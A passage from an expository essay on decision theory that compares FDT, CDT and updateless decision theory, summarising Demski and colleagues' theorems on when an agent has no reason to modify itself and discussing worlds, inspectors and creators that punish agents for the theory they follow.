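In Yudkowsky and Soares's equation, the agent imagines changing the output itself, not the reasoning that leads to it. So even if the guard and the inmate share most of their reasoning, as a defender of the act version might argue, changing one output in this way doesn't change the other. To change both, the agent has to vary something that both outputs depend on, such as the policy.

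The best policy may assign different actions to the two roles. If the lone defector got $5 instead of $3, having the guard defect and the inmate cooperate would give the guard $6 and the inmate nothing, for an average of $3. An inmate that treated its role as settled would defect and get $1. The repair therefore works only if the agent stays updateless about its role, which may require an inmate to accept a loss to benefit the guard it might have been.

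### What *Understanding Trust* proves

Demski and colleagues ask more generally when an agent has no reason to change its own properties. They want such results because designers of AI systems need to know whether a system's safety properties would survive if it could modify itself.

In this model, some actions force the agent to respond to a particular observation in a particular way. Every policy that includes such actions has an "effective" policy, which produces the same outward behaviour without modifying the agent. For example, a robot might rewire itself with a soldering iron so that it will cooperate. Under the effective policy, it only pretends to use the iron and then cooperates anyway.

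Their main assumption, Policy Fairness, is that two policies with the same effective behaviour have the same expected utility. They prove that an updateless agent that chooses whole policies never strictly prefers to modify itself, because any self-modifying policy has the same expected utility as its effective policy, which the agent could have chosen directly. In the guard and inmate game, for example, cooperating in both roles is worth $2.50 whether or not the agent rewires itself to do so. The agent might still modify itself when it is indifferent.

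Demski and colleagues are not satisfied with this result, because an agent that plans every response in a single calculation never has to trust a later self whose choices it can't foresee. They prove a similar result for Dai's first version of updateless decision theory, in which the agent chooses one response at a time. It needs five assumptions:

| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Limited Self-Modification | Each modification fixes the response to one other observation, and cannot force further modifications |
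| Fine-Grained Fairness | Forcing a response is worth the same as being an agent that would give that response anyway |
| Faith in Joint Argmax | The agent expects "whatever response is best" to be worth at least as much as the best response it could name |
| Action Coordination | The agent is certain that the response it will choose separately also belongs to the best pair of responses |
| Knowledge of Decision Procedure | The agent is certain that it will follow this theory, though it may not know what it will do |

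Action Coordination fails in the guard and inmate game if each copy expects the other to defect, since each would then defect even though the best pair of responses is to cooperate. The theorem therefore excludes the kind of problem that gave the act version of FDT a reason to replace itself. Demski and colleagues call the limits on self-modification severe. They compare Faith in Joint Argmax to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is.

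An updateless agent that keeps its theory also keeps the probabilities it started with, which may be poor. Demski and colleagues imagine a predictor who shows the agent some practice tosses of a coin of unknown bias, then tosses it again. On heads, he asks for $10. On tails, he may pay $100, depending on whether the agent would have paid on heads. If he considers only what the agent would do after the practice tosses it actually saw, the agent should use them to estimate the bias, and pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If he averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, it should pay regardless of which ones it saw.

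The best policy therefore uses the evidence when the predictor does. Demski and colleagues want to extend this to agents with limited computing power, whose early beliefs can be almost arbitrary, but have not yet found a way.

### Worlds that punish a theory

Without a fairness assumption, no theorem could show that agents will keep their theories, because agents might be punished for keeping them. Schwarz imagines someone who gives FDT agents only bad options and CDT agents excellent ones. An engineer in that world should not build an FDT agent. A commenter replied that this is no objection to FDT, because an agent can choose any act that another theory would recommend but can't change which theory it started with.

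An agent that can modify itself may still be able to avoid a penalty for following a particular decision theory. Suppose an inspector imposes a $100 fine on anyone who follows FDT at noon, and the agent can switch to CDT at eleven. If switching would reduce its payoff in each later game against a copy from $2 to $1, FDT itself recommends switching when the agent expects fewer than 100 such games. Policy Fairness fails here because the inspector would fine an agent for following FDT even if it behaved exactly like a CDT agent.

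*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a reply to Bentham's Bulldog, argues that such worlds cancel out. For every world that gives $1,000,000 only to followers of CDT, there is another that gives it only to followers of FDT. Let c and f be the weights we give to these two worlds, and let n be the weight we give to Newcomb's problem, where FDT agents get $1,000,000 and CDT agents get $1,000. The total advantage of FDT is then

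999,000n + 1,000,000(f − c)

If c equals f, only Newcomb's problem affects the comparison, and FDT is better. But CDT is better if c exceeds f by more than 0.999n. Equal weights are a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing about her world, but an agent with evidence that its neighbours dislike FDT has no reason to keep them equal. One commenter objects that Newcomb's problem is itself unfair, since the predictor punishes people who choose the act with the best causal effects.

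A theory's reputation can act as a milder punishment. In a game that Soares and Fallenstein discuss, a human and an updateless agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers total 10 or less, each player gets that many dollars as they wrote down, and otherwise neither gets anything. The human has heard that such agents are powerful predictors, so she writes 9 and trusts the agent to foresee this and write 1. The agent does so and gets $1. She might have offered an equal split to an agent with a worse reputation for prediction. If she relies only on what she has heard, this agent can't do better by writing a higher number, because it would then get nothing.

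### A creator who selects by decision theory

Prometheus looks only at what people would do with the boxes, so he does not punish them for their theory. He would create a one-boxer who thought it unlucky to take two boxes as readily as one who followed FDT. Two people with the same effective policy have the same chance of existing, so Policy Fairness holds.

Suppose another creator makes only people who he predicts will follow CDT, whatever they would do with the boxes, and he is right with probability *a*. A follower of CDT then exists with probability *a*, and a follower of FDT with probability 1 − *a*. An FDT agent whom he creates by mistake should take both boxes, because her existence does not depend on what FDT outputs for the boxes. She acts just as a CDT agent would. But this creator does punish a theory, because she was less likely to exist and no policy for the boxes could have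 improved her chances.

A third creator makes only people he predicts will switch from FDT to CDT once alive. Let a be the probability that he predicts correctly, V the value of a life spent following FDT, and c the value lost over that life by switching. Switching has an expected value of a(V − c), and keeping FDT has an expected value of (1 − a)V. At a = 0.9, FDT recommends switching if c is less than 8/9 of V, even though the chooser already exists and will only lose by switching.

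Whether she must give up her theory depends on what the creator checks. If he checks only how she will behave, she can act as a CDT agent would for the rest of her life and keep FDT as her reason for doing so. If he insists that she replace FDT itself, Policy Fairness fails, and the theorem gives her no reason to keep FDT.
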